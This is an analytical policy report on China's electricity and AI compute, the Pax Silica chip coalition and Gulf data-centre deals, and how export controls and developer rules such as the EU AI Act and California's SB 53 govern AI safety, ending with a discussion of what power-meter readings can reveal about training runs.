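Chinese oil imports fell 32% in the second quarter, but oil generates hardly any of China's electricity. Drivers responded partly by using electric cars more, and charging rose by 60%, which moved some energy demand from oil to the grid. Geall (2026), in *China is weathering the Hormuz energy crisis*, credits stockpiles and a decade of electrification for the country's resilience. Ethan Kessler, in *Continuity in Energy Strategy Amid U.S.–Iran War*, writes that the energy plan China published after the June ceasefire commits it to more stockpiling, more electrification and more overland pipelines.

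The crisis could have hurt some data centres if it had lasted longer. RiEnergia warned that a long gas shortage would raise power costs in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the coastal areas that had moved furthest from coal to gas. However, it thought outright shortages were unlikely.

A mine explosion in Shanxi province in late May did more damage to China's coal supply than any event in the Gulf. After the explosion, 155 mines closed for safety checks, and national coal output in June was almost 10% lower than a year earlier. China covered part of the loss by importing nearly 30% more coal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that China's energy security has always depended on coal rather than oil or gas. If so, the main risks lie in its own mines, and foreign suppliers are more of a backup than a threat.

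### Power that goes unused

China's biggest electricity problem is that its grid often can't use the wind and solar power available. Global Energy Monitor estimates that 360 terawatt-hours of this power went to waste in the first half of 2026, more than twice what all Chinese data centres used in 2025. Official figures for 2025, which put the waste at 6% for wind and 5% for solar, imply a much smaller loss of about 134 terawatt-hours over the whole year, but Myllyvirta says the official data have understated the problem by a wide margin.

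Contracts are a large part of the reason China wastes wind and solar power. Coal plants sell most of their output months ahead at fixed prices, and operators fix the volumes on long-distance power lines in advance. Coal plants therefore have little reason to reduce their output when the wind picks up, and a line that could take the surplus to another province may have no room in its schedule. Batteries help, but China added fewer in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The power-sector plan published in August lets some provinces waste up to 15% of their wind and solar power, up from 10%.

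Beijing can relieve this bottleneck by changing its own rules. The bottleneck also gives the government a reason to put data centres where the unused power is.

### Moving the computers to the power

China has sent electricity from its west to its east for decades. By July 2026 it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, according to Global Times, and could move more than 380 gigawatts between regions. But Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, points out that transmission and delivery can easily double the price of desert solar power sent east.

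Moving data is much cheaper than moving electricity. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that across the country in about 13 hours, while the training run took weeks.

The Eastern Data, Western Computing project is based on this difference. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an opinion article in a state-run magazine, says the government outlined the project in 2021 to move training, storage and other work that can wait to the west, while keeping services that need quick responses near their users. Officials designated eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. According to the article, building and running a data centre in the west costs 50–70% as much as in the east. That figure probably excludes chips, which cost the same in both regions.

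Guizhou, a poor and hilly province in the south-west, attracted data-centre operators with its cool climate and renewable power. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports better jobs and infrastructure there but also high local debt, and cites researchers who see limited economic benefits.

A newer policy connects data centres directly to wind and solar farms. In May 2026 a 500-megawatt solar farm began supplying a China Mobile data centre in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, and a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm was due to follow in September. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026), another state-media report, says the two will be able to meet the cluster's demand of 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year, including data centres still to come. Dividing by the hours in a year gives the average load:

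2,290,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 261 megawatts

At China's average output for wind and solar, the two farms would generate about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, well above what the cluster needs. The data centres would still need the grid or batteries on calm nights. The average load is small for a national hub with ten large data-centre parks. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has almost five times as much power for its computing equipment alone.

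Moving data centres west doesn't by itself make their power clean. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* reports that new data centres must get 80% of their power from renewable sources, but Beijing Review cites an IEA estimate that about 70% of the electricity used by Chinese data centres still comes from coal.

The third policy supports Chinese chipmakers. Industrial electricity in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia already costs about 30% less than on the coast, and subsidies bring the price below 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour for data centres in the national hubs if they use domestic chips. The subsidies help to offset those chips' higher power use.

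### The electricity cost of one operation

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, shows how China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that are each about three times as fast as the 910C. The figures below are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

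| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 180 quadrillion | 300 quadrillion |
| Power | 145 kilowatts | 559 kilowatts |
| Energy per operation | 0.81 picojoules | 1.87 picojoules |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 576 | 1,229 |

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a system's power by its speed in operations per second gives the energy it uses per operation. The Huawei system performs 1.7 times as many operations per second as the Nvidia rack but draws 3.9 times the power, so it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

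Multiplying the energy by the price of electricity gives the cost. With Weijin's prices, Huawei's cost in China relative to Nvidia's in the United States is

(1.87 × 5.6) ÷ (0.81 × 9.1) ≈ 1.42

So the electricity for each operation costs about 140% as much in China, despite the subsidy. (The Weijin article at one point mistakenly says 140% *more electricity*; the Huawei system uses 130% more per operation.) SemiAnalysis' own summary gives an energy ratio of 2.5 rather than 2.3, which would raise the relative cost to 154%.

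The result depends heavily on the price.

| Chinese price | US cents per kilowatt-hour | Huawei's cost relative to Nvidia's in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Xie's cost of solar power at the plant | 2.0 | 51% |
| Break-even price | 3.9 | 100% |
| Subsidised western price | 5.6 | 142% |
| 30% below the US average | 6.4 | 162% |
| Same as the US average | 9.1 | 231% |

Solar power at two cents would make Huawei's chips cheaper to power than Nvidia's, but the batteries or backup supply needed at night would add to the cost.

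Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on work that depends on memory speed, such as answering users' questions. Per unit of memory speed, the Huawei system uses 1.8 times as much power as Nvidia's, so at the same subsidised price its electricity costs only about 11% more.

Even the larger gap is small in money terms. If both systems average 40% of their top speed while drawing full power, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 56 gigawatt-hours on the Nvidia system, costing $5.1 million, and about 130 gigawatt-hours on the Huawei system, costing $7.3 million. The extra $2.2 million hardly matters to a company that can afford the chips for such a run. At Colossus 2, electricity is only about 8% of the combined cost of equipment and power. This is a weakness in Xie's argument that AI models are becoming a commodity whose price will follow the cost of electricity, since he calls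 electricity the main cost of AI services.

These are 2025 systems, and there is little sign that Huawei has since caught up on efficiency. Huawei lists 58.8 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and a 100-kilowatt power supply for one cabinet of its newer Atlas 950. If the cabinet drew all of that power, each operation would take 1.7 picojoules, compared with about 0.4 for the GB200 if, like the H100, it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The cabinet may draw much less than its limit, so the true gap could be far smaller. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system can serve up to ten times as many requests per megawatt as the GB200's generation. That is the manufacturer's best result, for one model, but even a fraction of that gain would widen the gap.

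### More power, the same number of chips

A country's computing speed depends on both its chips and its power. Suppose it has N chips, each able to perform s operations per second using e joules for each operation, and P watts to run them. Its total speed is then

the smaller of N × s and P ÷ e

More electricity helps a country that has more chips than it can power, but not one that can already power them all.

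Take the 600,000 or so Ascend 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Each one's share of a CloudMatrix system's power is 559 ÷ 384 ≈ 1.46 kilowatts, so running them all would take

600,000 × 1.46 kilowatts ≈ 0.87 gigawatts

Nvidia's GB200 chips could do the same work with about 0.38 gigawatts. The inefficiency therefore adds about half a gigawatt to China's power demand, or 4.3 terawatt-hours a year, which is 0.04% of its electricity. China can easily supply that much, but doubling its electricity supply would not make those 600,000 chips do any more work.

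A year of China's planned 910C production would equal about 450,000 H100s, less than a third of the compute at Colossus 2. To match that site, China would need almost two million 910Cs, which would take more than three years to produce at the planned rate. China could easily power those chips, which would use about 0.24% of the electricity it generates.

Abundant power has some less direct benefits. Chinese companies can keep running old chips that companies in a country short of power would have replaced, and Huawei can design for speed without worrying much about electricity costs. The shortage of chips may also end. Bernstein expects China's supply of less powerful processors, the kind used to run finished models, to exceed demand by 2028, although the high-end chips used for training remain scarce. If chips became plentiful, electricity would start to limit how many China could use, and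 its large supply would then be a real advantage over the United States.

### Idle data centres and a large new cluster

Reuters reported in July 2025 that some data centres in western China, where electricity is cheap, were using as little as 20% of their capacity, which suggests that Chinese AI doesn't lack power. Reuters later attributed the low use to slow data transfer, which makes many sites unsuitable for services that have to respond immediately. Distance alone can't explain the delay, because light crosses 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 10 milliseconds, so the networks probably need work. Slow responses shouldn't matter for training, but training runs didn't fill these sites either. This suggests that the sites lacked suitable chips, or that local governments built them without customers in mind.

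Data centre construction has continued anyway. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties are winning data centres from some major cities, amid concerns about overbuilding. In late August, Hohhot and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan (about $20 billion), according to Global Times. Such agreements are weak evidence of how much of the capacity anyone will use.

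Spending by Chinese companies also suggests that power isn't the main limit. Bernstein expects them to invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than analysts expect Amazon alone to spend on all its capital projects, which include warehouses. China has also been slower than the United States to bring new computing power into use, which Reuters takes as a sign that chip controls still hold it back, though Chinese companies also have less money. Public investment could narrow the difference. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a $295 billion plan for a national computing grid that would run mostly on domestic chips.

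The best evidence for China's approach is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, in central China. Global Times calls it the country's first entirely domestic AI cluster with 100,000 accelerator cards, and reported in September 2026 that it had been running for more than a month. The newspaper says the cluster fits into a hall of about 2,000 square metres, with its electronics immersed in cooling liquid, and could handle 5–10% of China's demand for AI output if it did nothing else. These are state-media claims about a showpiece, but a working cluster of this size would mean that Chinese companies can link domestic chips in the very large numbers that training requires. Li's article credits the national grid with making such a dense site possible, but electricity can't have been the hard part. If each card drew as much power as a 910C does in Huawei's system, the whole cluster would need about 150 megawatts,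 which many American sites already exceed. If the cards were also as fast as 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 75,000 H100s, or a twentieth of Colossus 2.

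## Pax Silica and the Gulf data-centre agreements

China is trying to bring as much of the AI supply chain as it can inside its borders. The United States depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for its chips. Since December 2025 it has tried to organise its partners into a coalition called Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace". Two of the members, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, make no advanced chips but have energy and money. The UAE and its neighbour Saudi Arabia have also made separate agreements to get American chips.

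### What the signatories promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no targets, deadlines, budget or procedure for settling disputes. Signatories "encourage" partnerships along the supply chain, "seek" to build trusted data centres and "understand the importance" of dealing with non-market practices. Their closest commitment to supplying chips is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. On export controls, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", which leaves each government free to keep its own. The text does not mention China, but it does mention overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry.

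Energy appears twice, in a list of things AI is driving up demand for and later at the end of a list of areas for partnership. Nobody commits to supplying fuel, building power lines or sharing equipment.

A second text, the San Francisco Declaration, gives energy a slightly different role. Ten members signed it on 15 November 2026 (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). It classes energy networks, along with ports and communications, as critical infrastructure that members should protect from disruption and hostile control. That covers dangers like remote access to Chinese inverters, but not the wait for a grid connection. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security, but none is specifically about energy.

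### Who joined and what they bring

Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. Other accounts list nine or eleven founders, probably because they include governments that attended the first summit but signed later or not at all. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* argues that Washington chose members for what they could contribute, though this is clearer for the early members than the later ones.

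| Signed | Members | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States | Chip design, cloud companies |
| | South Korea | High-bandwidth memory |
| | Japan | Silicon wafers and other chip materials |
| | Australia | Minerals |
| | Israel, United Kingdom | Chip design, venture capital |
| | Singapore | Chip factories, finance, shipping |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Energy and capital |
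| February 2026 | India | Engineers, mineral processing |
| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Norway | Network equipment, minerals |
| April 2026 | Philippines | Minerals, electronics assembly |
| June 2026 | Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines |
| | European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan | Varied |
| July 2026 | Italy | Varied |

ITIF counts 25 signatories to Pax Silica by August. Published lists differ on whether a few countries, including Chile, Panama and Portugal, have signed. Some of the disagreement may come from a separate statement on AI opportunity, which 35 countries signed. Estonia signed an AI declaration in June but is only an observer of Pax Silica (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). In late August, Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed joining, partly to help the country's laser industry enter chip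 supply chains (Office of the Government of Lithuania, *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis*, 2026).

The most important non-signatory is Taiwan, which makes nearly all leading AI chips but takes part only as a partner. The Atlantic Council points out that members still depend on countries outside the coalition for raw materials, and that Australia and India can't meet the need alone. Kazakhstan and the Philippines, which joined later, will help with some minerals, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has half of the world's cobalt reserves, is not a member. The Atlantic Council recommends a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore.

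### Money announced and money spent

In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Congress would have to provide the money. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the small American outlet Bureaucracy Times, found no public record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Japan's SoftBank and the state investors Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE are also supposed to invest.

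Even if all $250 million arrives, it is a small sum for this industry. At the cost of Colossus 2, about $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for

$250 million ÷ $38,000 million ≈ 0.0066 gigawatts

or less than seven megawatts of data centre. It is also only about 3% of the $7.3 billion that CSIS counts in American commitments to rare-earth projects. The fund could still matter if it persuades private investors to put in much more, which is how the State Department presents it.

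The second project is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. Trusted companies that ship chips and other AI goods would get faster customs clearance in return for verified records of what they are sending. Bean supports Pax Silica and notes that the data could also help to enforce export controls, so the system could give Washington another source of information on who buys what. The State Department invited bids for up to $50 million on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. But the public listing showed total funding of $0, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

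The largest plan is a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines. A Philippine Senate hearing in August was told that it could create 200,000 jobs and attract about $70 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Bean wrote at about the same time that the deals with companies still had to be finalised. The project has also led to a dispute over sovereignty. In May the head of the agency that manages the land said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, replied that his remarks had been taken out of context.

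Bean considers a training programme with Stanford University one of the coalition's few tangible results so far, and wants to see some concrete investments by its first anniversary on 12 December 2026.

### Chips for energy and money

The Gulf agreements involve far more money and equipment than anything Pax Silica has produced. They also let Gulf states export electricity indirectly. Abu Dhabi can't send power to California, but it can use the power to run chips and send back the results. American companies get sites in countries where the government controls the land, the utility and the permits, so they may avoid the long waits they face at home. Gulf governments gain an industry that could outlast demand for their oil.

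The main plans date from President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. The UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle. Saudi Arabia, which does not appear on the lists of Pax Silica members, set up a state-owned AI company called Humain at about the same time.

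| Project | Planned size | First stage or target date | American licences announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | 200 megawatts in 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips for G42 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 1.9 gigawatts | By 2030 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
| Microsoft with G42's data-centre company, UAE | 200 megawatts | From late 2026 | Equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips |

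The licences cover much less than the plans. The GB300 is a newer version of Nvidia's GB200, whose 72-chip rack draws 145 kilowatts, or about two kilowatts per chip. If the GB300 needs about the same, each licence for 35,000 chips would fill

35,000 × 2 kilowatts = 70 megawatts

That is 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus. In May 2025 Reuters reported a much larger preliminary agreement, under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. At two kilowatts per chip, a year's imports would use about a gigawatt, so the UAE would need five years of imports at the full rate to fill the campus. The US government can therefore set the speed of construction by deciding how many chips to license. Its chip rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements for the Gulf states.

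Microsoft had made the most visible progress by the end of 2025. It said that November that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, before counting the new licences. Added together, and converted by their TPP scores, these come to

(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 26,000 H100s

which is less than 2% of the compute at Colossus 2. G42 had begun building the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, but a building without licensed chips adds no computing power.

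### What Washington asked for in return

The Gulf states are paying partly with investment in the United States. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion. Such totals usually include investments that would have happened anyway. American data centres also need grid connections more than they need investors, so Emirati money can do little about the shortage of grid connections that makes Abu Dhabi attractive.

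The security conditions are meant to prevent the smuggling of chips to China, the rental of chips by Chinese companies, and the theft of model weights. The Commerce Department said that G42 and Humain would have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave few details. The earlier partnership between Microsoft and G42 is the best guide to what these requirements might involve. Under that partnership, G42 had to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties to China, and Microsoft runs the computers. American companies would reportedly use four-fifths of the UAE's chips, which is consistent with this approach.

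These conditions are easier to enforce than those on a sale to China, because a Gulf buyer wants many more chips over several years, and a company that breaks the terms could lose its next shipment. The Gulf states have less leverage in return. They could cut power to a site or seize the chips, but American companies would lose only the computing power they had placed there, and nobody would invest in the next site. The Gulf's energy is valuable to Washington but is not a chokepoint, because other countries can also offer cheap power.

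### The war reaches the data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war that followed halted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. In early March Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain. Banks and other customers lost services. These were ordinary cloud sites rather than the new AI campuses, but in April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE by name.

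The strikes exposed a risk that the licence conditions did not cover. An operator can protect ordinary cloud services by keeping copies at several sites, but can't easily do the same for a large training run. A five-gigawatt campus is therefore a large target that would be hard to replace. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, it would be worth about $190 billion.

Closing the Strait of Hormuz disrupts a Gulf data centre much less than bombing the site does. The UAE's power stations burn gas from its own fields and from an undersea pipeline, and a nuclear plant produces about a quarter of the country's electricity. Chips usually arrive by air. Transformers and other heavy equipment come by sea, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia both have ports outside the strait.

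The Gulf members bring energy and capital to Pax Silica. A long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would leave them with energy for local data centres, but lost export income would reduce the capital available to build them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can send part of their oil through pipelines that avoid the strait, but Qatar has no other route for its liquefied gas.

Neither government backed away. Helberg said in March that the war had shown what happens when "chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" become a battlefield, and that it made American work with the UAE on AI "even more meaningful". The UAE and Qatar both signed the San Francisco Declaration eight months later. This is good evidence of political commitment, but companies and insurers may assess the risk differently.

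### Helium and gas for chip factories

The war also threatened chip production thousands of kilometres away. Qatar makes about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas at the same complex where it liquefies gas for export. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers because it conducts heat well and is chemically inert. South Korea, the centre of the memory-chip industry, bought nearly two-thirds of its helium from Qatar in 2025.

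Iranian attacks stopped production at the Ras Laffan complex in early March. That month, the head of QatarEnergy told Reuters that the damage would cut Qatar's helium exports by about 14% even after a restart. Large stockpiles are hard to keep because liquid helium slowly boils away and a shipping container holds it for only a few weeks.

Helium nevertheless gives fairly little leverage over chipmakers. The United States produces more of it than Qatar does, and chip factories can recycle part of what they use. Because helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, chipmakers can also outbid most other buyers, as they can for gallium. South Korean memory makers said they had stocks and other suppliers. Qatar did not want to withhold its helium, and Iran had the leverage because it could stop both production and shipping without controlling any of the gas.

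The greater danger was probably to Taiwan's electricity supply. The island generated nearly half of its electricity from gas, bought about a third of its liquefied gas from Qatar, and required reserves of only about 11 days. TSMC's factories can't run without that power, so a fuel shortage in Taiwan could reduce the supply of AI chips to American data centres even if every American power station kept running. Taiwan bought replacement cargoes elsewhere at a higher price, but it can do this only while the world market has gas to sell and ships can reach the island. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore be far more serious than the closure of Hormuz.

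### Trusted supply or a new dependence

Supporters argue that no country can secure the supply chain alone. In February, Helberg told a Washington audience that the coalition worked on policy, such as protecting infrastructure and countering dumping, and on projects, such as logistics and factories (CSIS, *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg*, 2026). He also called for coordinating mineral purchases with the manufacturers who would use the minerals. This makes sense because a refinery outside China needs customers that will stay when Chinese prices fall. Bean concedes that critics call the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, but still thinks it is the best available forum for this kind of cooperation.

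There is also a diplomatic case for Pax Silica. It lets the UAE, India and Singapore sign the same text as Japan and Britain. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had placed all three below America's closest allies, and the Atlantic Council reports that they resented it. But a declaration this easy to sign was always likely to attract signatures, so its growth from seven members to 25 is weak evidence of what they would do in a crisis.

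China objects that the coalition exists to shut it out. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. "Exclusive" is a largely fair description of the coalition's aim, but some of its members also have ties to China. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched, and Kazakhstan sells China uranium. When asked whether members would have to choose sides, Helberg said that many had relationships with China and that he hoped for a "reasonable understanding" about security.

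European critics worry more about Washington. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the declaration a political message with no new policy instruments. The paper predicts that the United States will divide countries into allies, which would get priority during a disruption, and clients, which could buy chips only on American terms. According to the headline of The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, France called the pact colonisation. The article also gives the counterargument that Europe can't make the chips it needs and has more influence inside the group than outside.

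Pax Silica membership has since offered little protection from American decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The National reported in its article on that month's Pax Silica summit. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day Washington put it among the five countries whose buyers now generally need licences for advanced chips. Singapore appears to be both an ally and a client, so Elcano's distinction between the two is too neat.

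The members have hedged accordingly. Before joining, the European Commission stressed that the declaration was "not legally binding" and did not affect the EU's export controls or its freedom to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It also planned to ask the United States to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without export restrictions, which suggests it did not think membership guaranteed supply. Some governments, including France's, wanted assurances that Washington would not use the coalition to divide them.

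The Netherlands waited for the EU before it signed. *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) presents the decision as a way to strengthen Dutch trade and keep the country's lead in chipmaking equipment. On the same visit to Washington, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma objected to a bill in Congress that would ban sales to China of a whole class of ASML's older machines and pressure allies to follow. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) quotes him as saying that "cooperation by force" would be undesirable. The dispute helps explain why Pax Silica has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Washington can already enforce controls through its export law, and its partners would probably not sign an agreement that gave it more power.

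The Pax Silica declaration has no legal force, but it can still become hard to leave. Marco Perugini argues in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) that shared funds, training programmes and the fear of looking unreliable will tie Europe to American plans, and that the EU joined without a debate in the European Parliament. His objection to the procedure is strong, because a binding agreement on the same subjects would have needed Parliament's consent. The financial ties are still mostly hypothetical, since they depend on a fund with no confirmed spending. The EU would lose little by leaving now, but leaving would be much harder for the UAE, whose five-gigawatt campus needs American chips.

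## What input controls can and cannot do that rules on developers can

The published conditions on the Gulf's AI chips mostly concern who may use the chips and how to keep them secure. Washington can refuse to ship chips to Abu Dhabi, but once they arrive, few of its conditions affect how carefully developers test the models trained on them. Rules on developers cover that testing, but they work only on companies the government can compel.

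### What developers have to do

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a large model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Developers of models above the threshold of 10^25 training operations must normally test them, protect them from theft, and document the compute and energy used. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models itself and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

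California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, starting when training begins. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the Act sets no safety standard for the model itself. It mostly requires large developers to publish their plans and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

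The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

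In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules in their own favour. Anthropic could meet these duties more easily than a small competitor, but few small competitors can afford to train a frontier model.

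| | Whom it binds | What it covers | How officials or others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules | Exporters, data centres, chip factories | Where chips go and who uses them | Licences, ownership checks, shipment reports |
| EU AI Act | Developers of large models on the EU market | Testing, risk reduction, security, incidents | Documents, access to models, fines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Safety plans, incidents, internal use | Reports, whistleblowers, fines |
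| White House Accord | Companies that volunteer | Safety teams and internal controls | Outside auditors |
| Amodei's proposals | Frontier labs | Testing, risky training, pace of development | Outside testers, evaluators inside labs |

### What exporters have to show

The conditions an exporter must meet to sell H200 chips to China don't include showing that the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. The November 2026 rule depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters and how much compute they use. A Chinese company developing medical software can therefore trigger the same licence requirement as one developing tools for cyberattacks. An American company could rent the whole data centre without triggering it, no matter how carelessly it trains its models.

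Some agreements and export rules also cover how AI is developed or secured. Microsoft's partnership with G42 came with commitments to develop AI responsibly, and the repealed Diffusion Rule tried to protect the weights of the most advanced closed models. American officials could also make safety tests a condition of a chip licence. But these conditions would bind only buyers who still wanted American chips, and Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Refusing a licence gives American officials even less influence over safety, because a developer that expects no chips has nothing to gain by accepting conditions.

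Export controls also don't restrict American developers at home, although most of the world's new AI compute is in the United States. The controls can keep these developers ahead of Chinese ones, which would improve safety if the leaders were more careful or used the extra time to prepare defences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument after the Shenzhen summit, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. But a lead doesn't make a company careful, whereas Amodei's waiting period would require the leading labs to spend some of their lead on safety.

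### What a power meter can reveal

The case for governing safety through inputs is that they are much easier to observe than models. The EU and California already use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, partly because they can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. There are also few large data centers, and outsiders such as Epoch AI can already track many of them. This matters most for an international agreement, because neither Washington nor Beijing would simply trust the other's reports about its models.

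A power reading can set an upper limit on how much training a site has done. Suppose that its computers, excluding cooling, draw 100 megawatts for 90 days:

100 million watts × 7.78 million seconds = 7.78 × 10^14 joules

Nvidia's GB200 system uses 0.81 picojoules per 16-bit operation at top speed. If training reaches 40% of that speed while drawing full power, each operation takes about 2.03 picojoules, so the site could perform

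(7.78 × 10^14) ÷ (2.03 × 10^-12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 operations

The developer might instead reach only 20% of top speed, or reach 50% while using 8-bit numbers, which take about half the energy. Those assumptions give results from 1.9 × 10^26 to 9.6 × 10^26, a fivefold range. An inspector who didn't know which chips were inside would be even less certain.

The upper limit is still useful for small sites. One megawatt of GB200s running for a year could perform at most about 3.9 × 10^25 operations under the most favourable of these assumptions. An inspector could therefore rule out a training run of 10^26 operations there without entering the building.

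The limit is too high to be of much use at the largest sites. Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of IT power, so at GB200 efficiency it could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Spread over 90 days, that run would use only 2% of the site's electricity. A developer might therefore find it easier to hide a forbidden run in a huge, well-known data centre than in a secret one.

Second-to-second changes in power use can help distinguish training from serving users. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then slow down together while they exchange results, so power use rises and falls sharply. When chips are serving users, power use changes more gradually and often drops at night. But batteries smooth out the swings, and an operator could also hide them by giving idle chips pointless work. The difference is also shrinking because developers now train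 models partly by having them generate huge numbers of answers and scoring the results. Generating those answers uses power in much the same way as serving users.

An electricity meter cannot show which model is running or whether anyone has tested it. It also could not verify Amodei's waiting period, because a lab could keep its chips equally busy with customers' requests. It could, however, expose a false report of energy use, which the EU requires developers to document. A claim to have trained a model with less energy than the run physically needed would be suspicious.

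Counting chips gives another upper limit, but outsiders can't count them accurately. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China is more than five times the lower end. A reliable count would need serial numbers, sales records and inspections.

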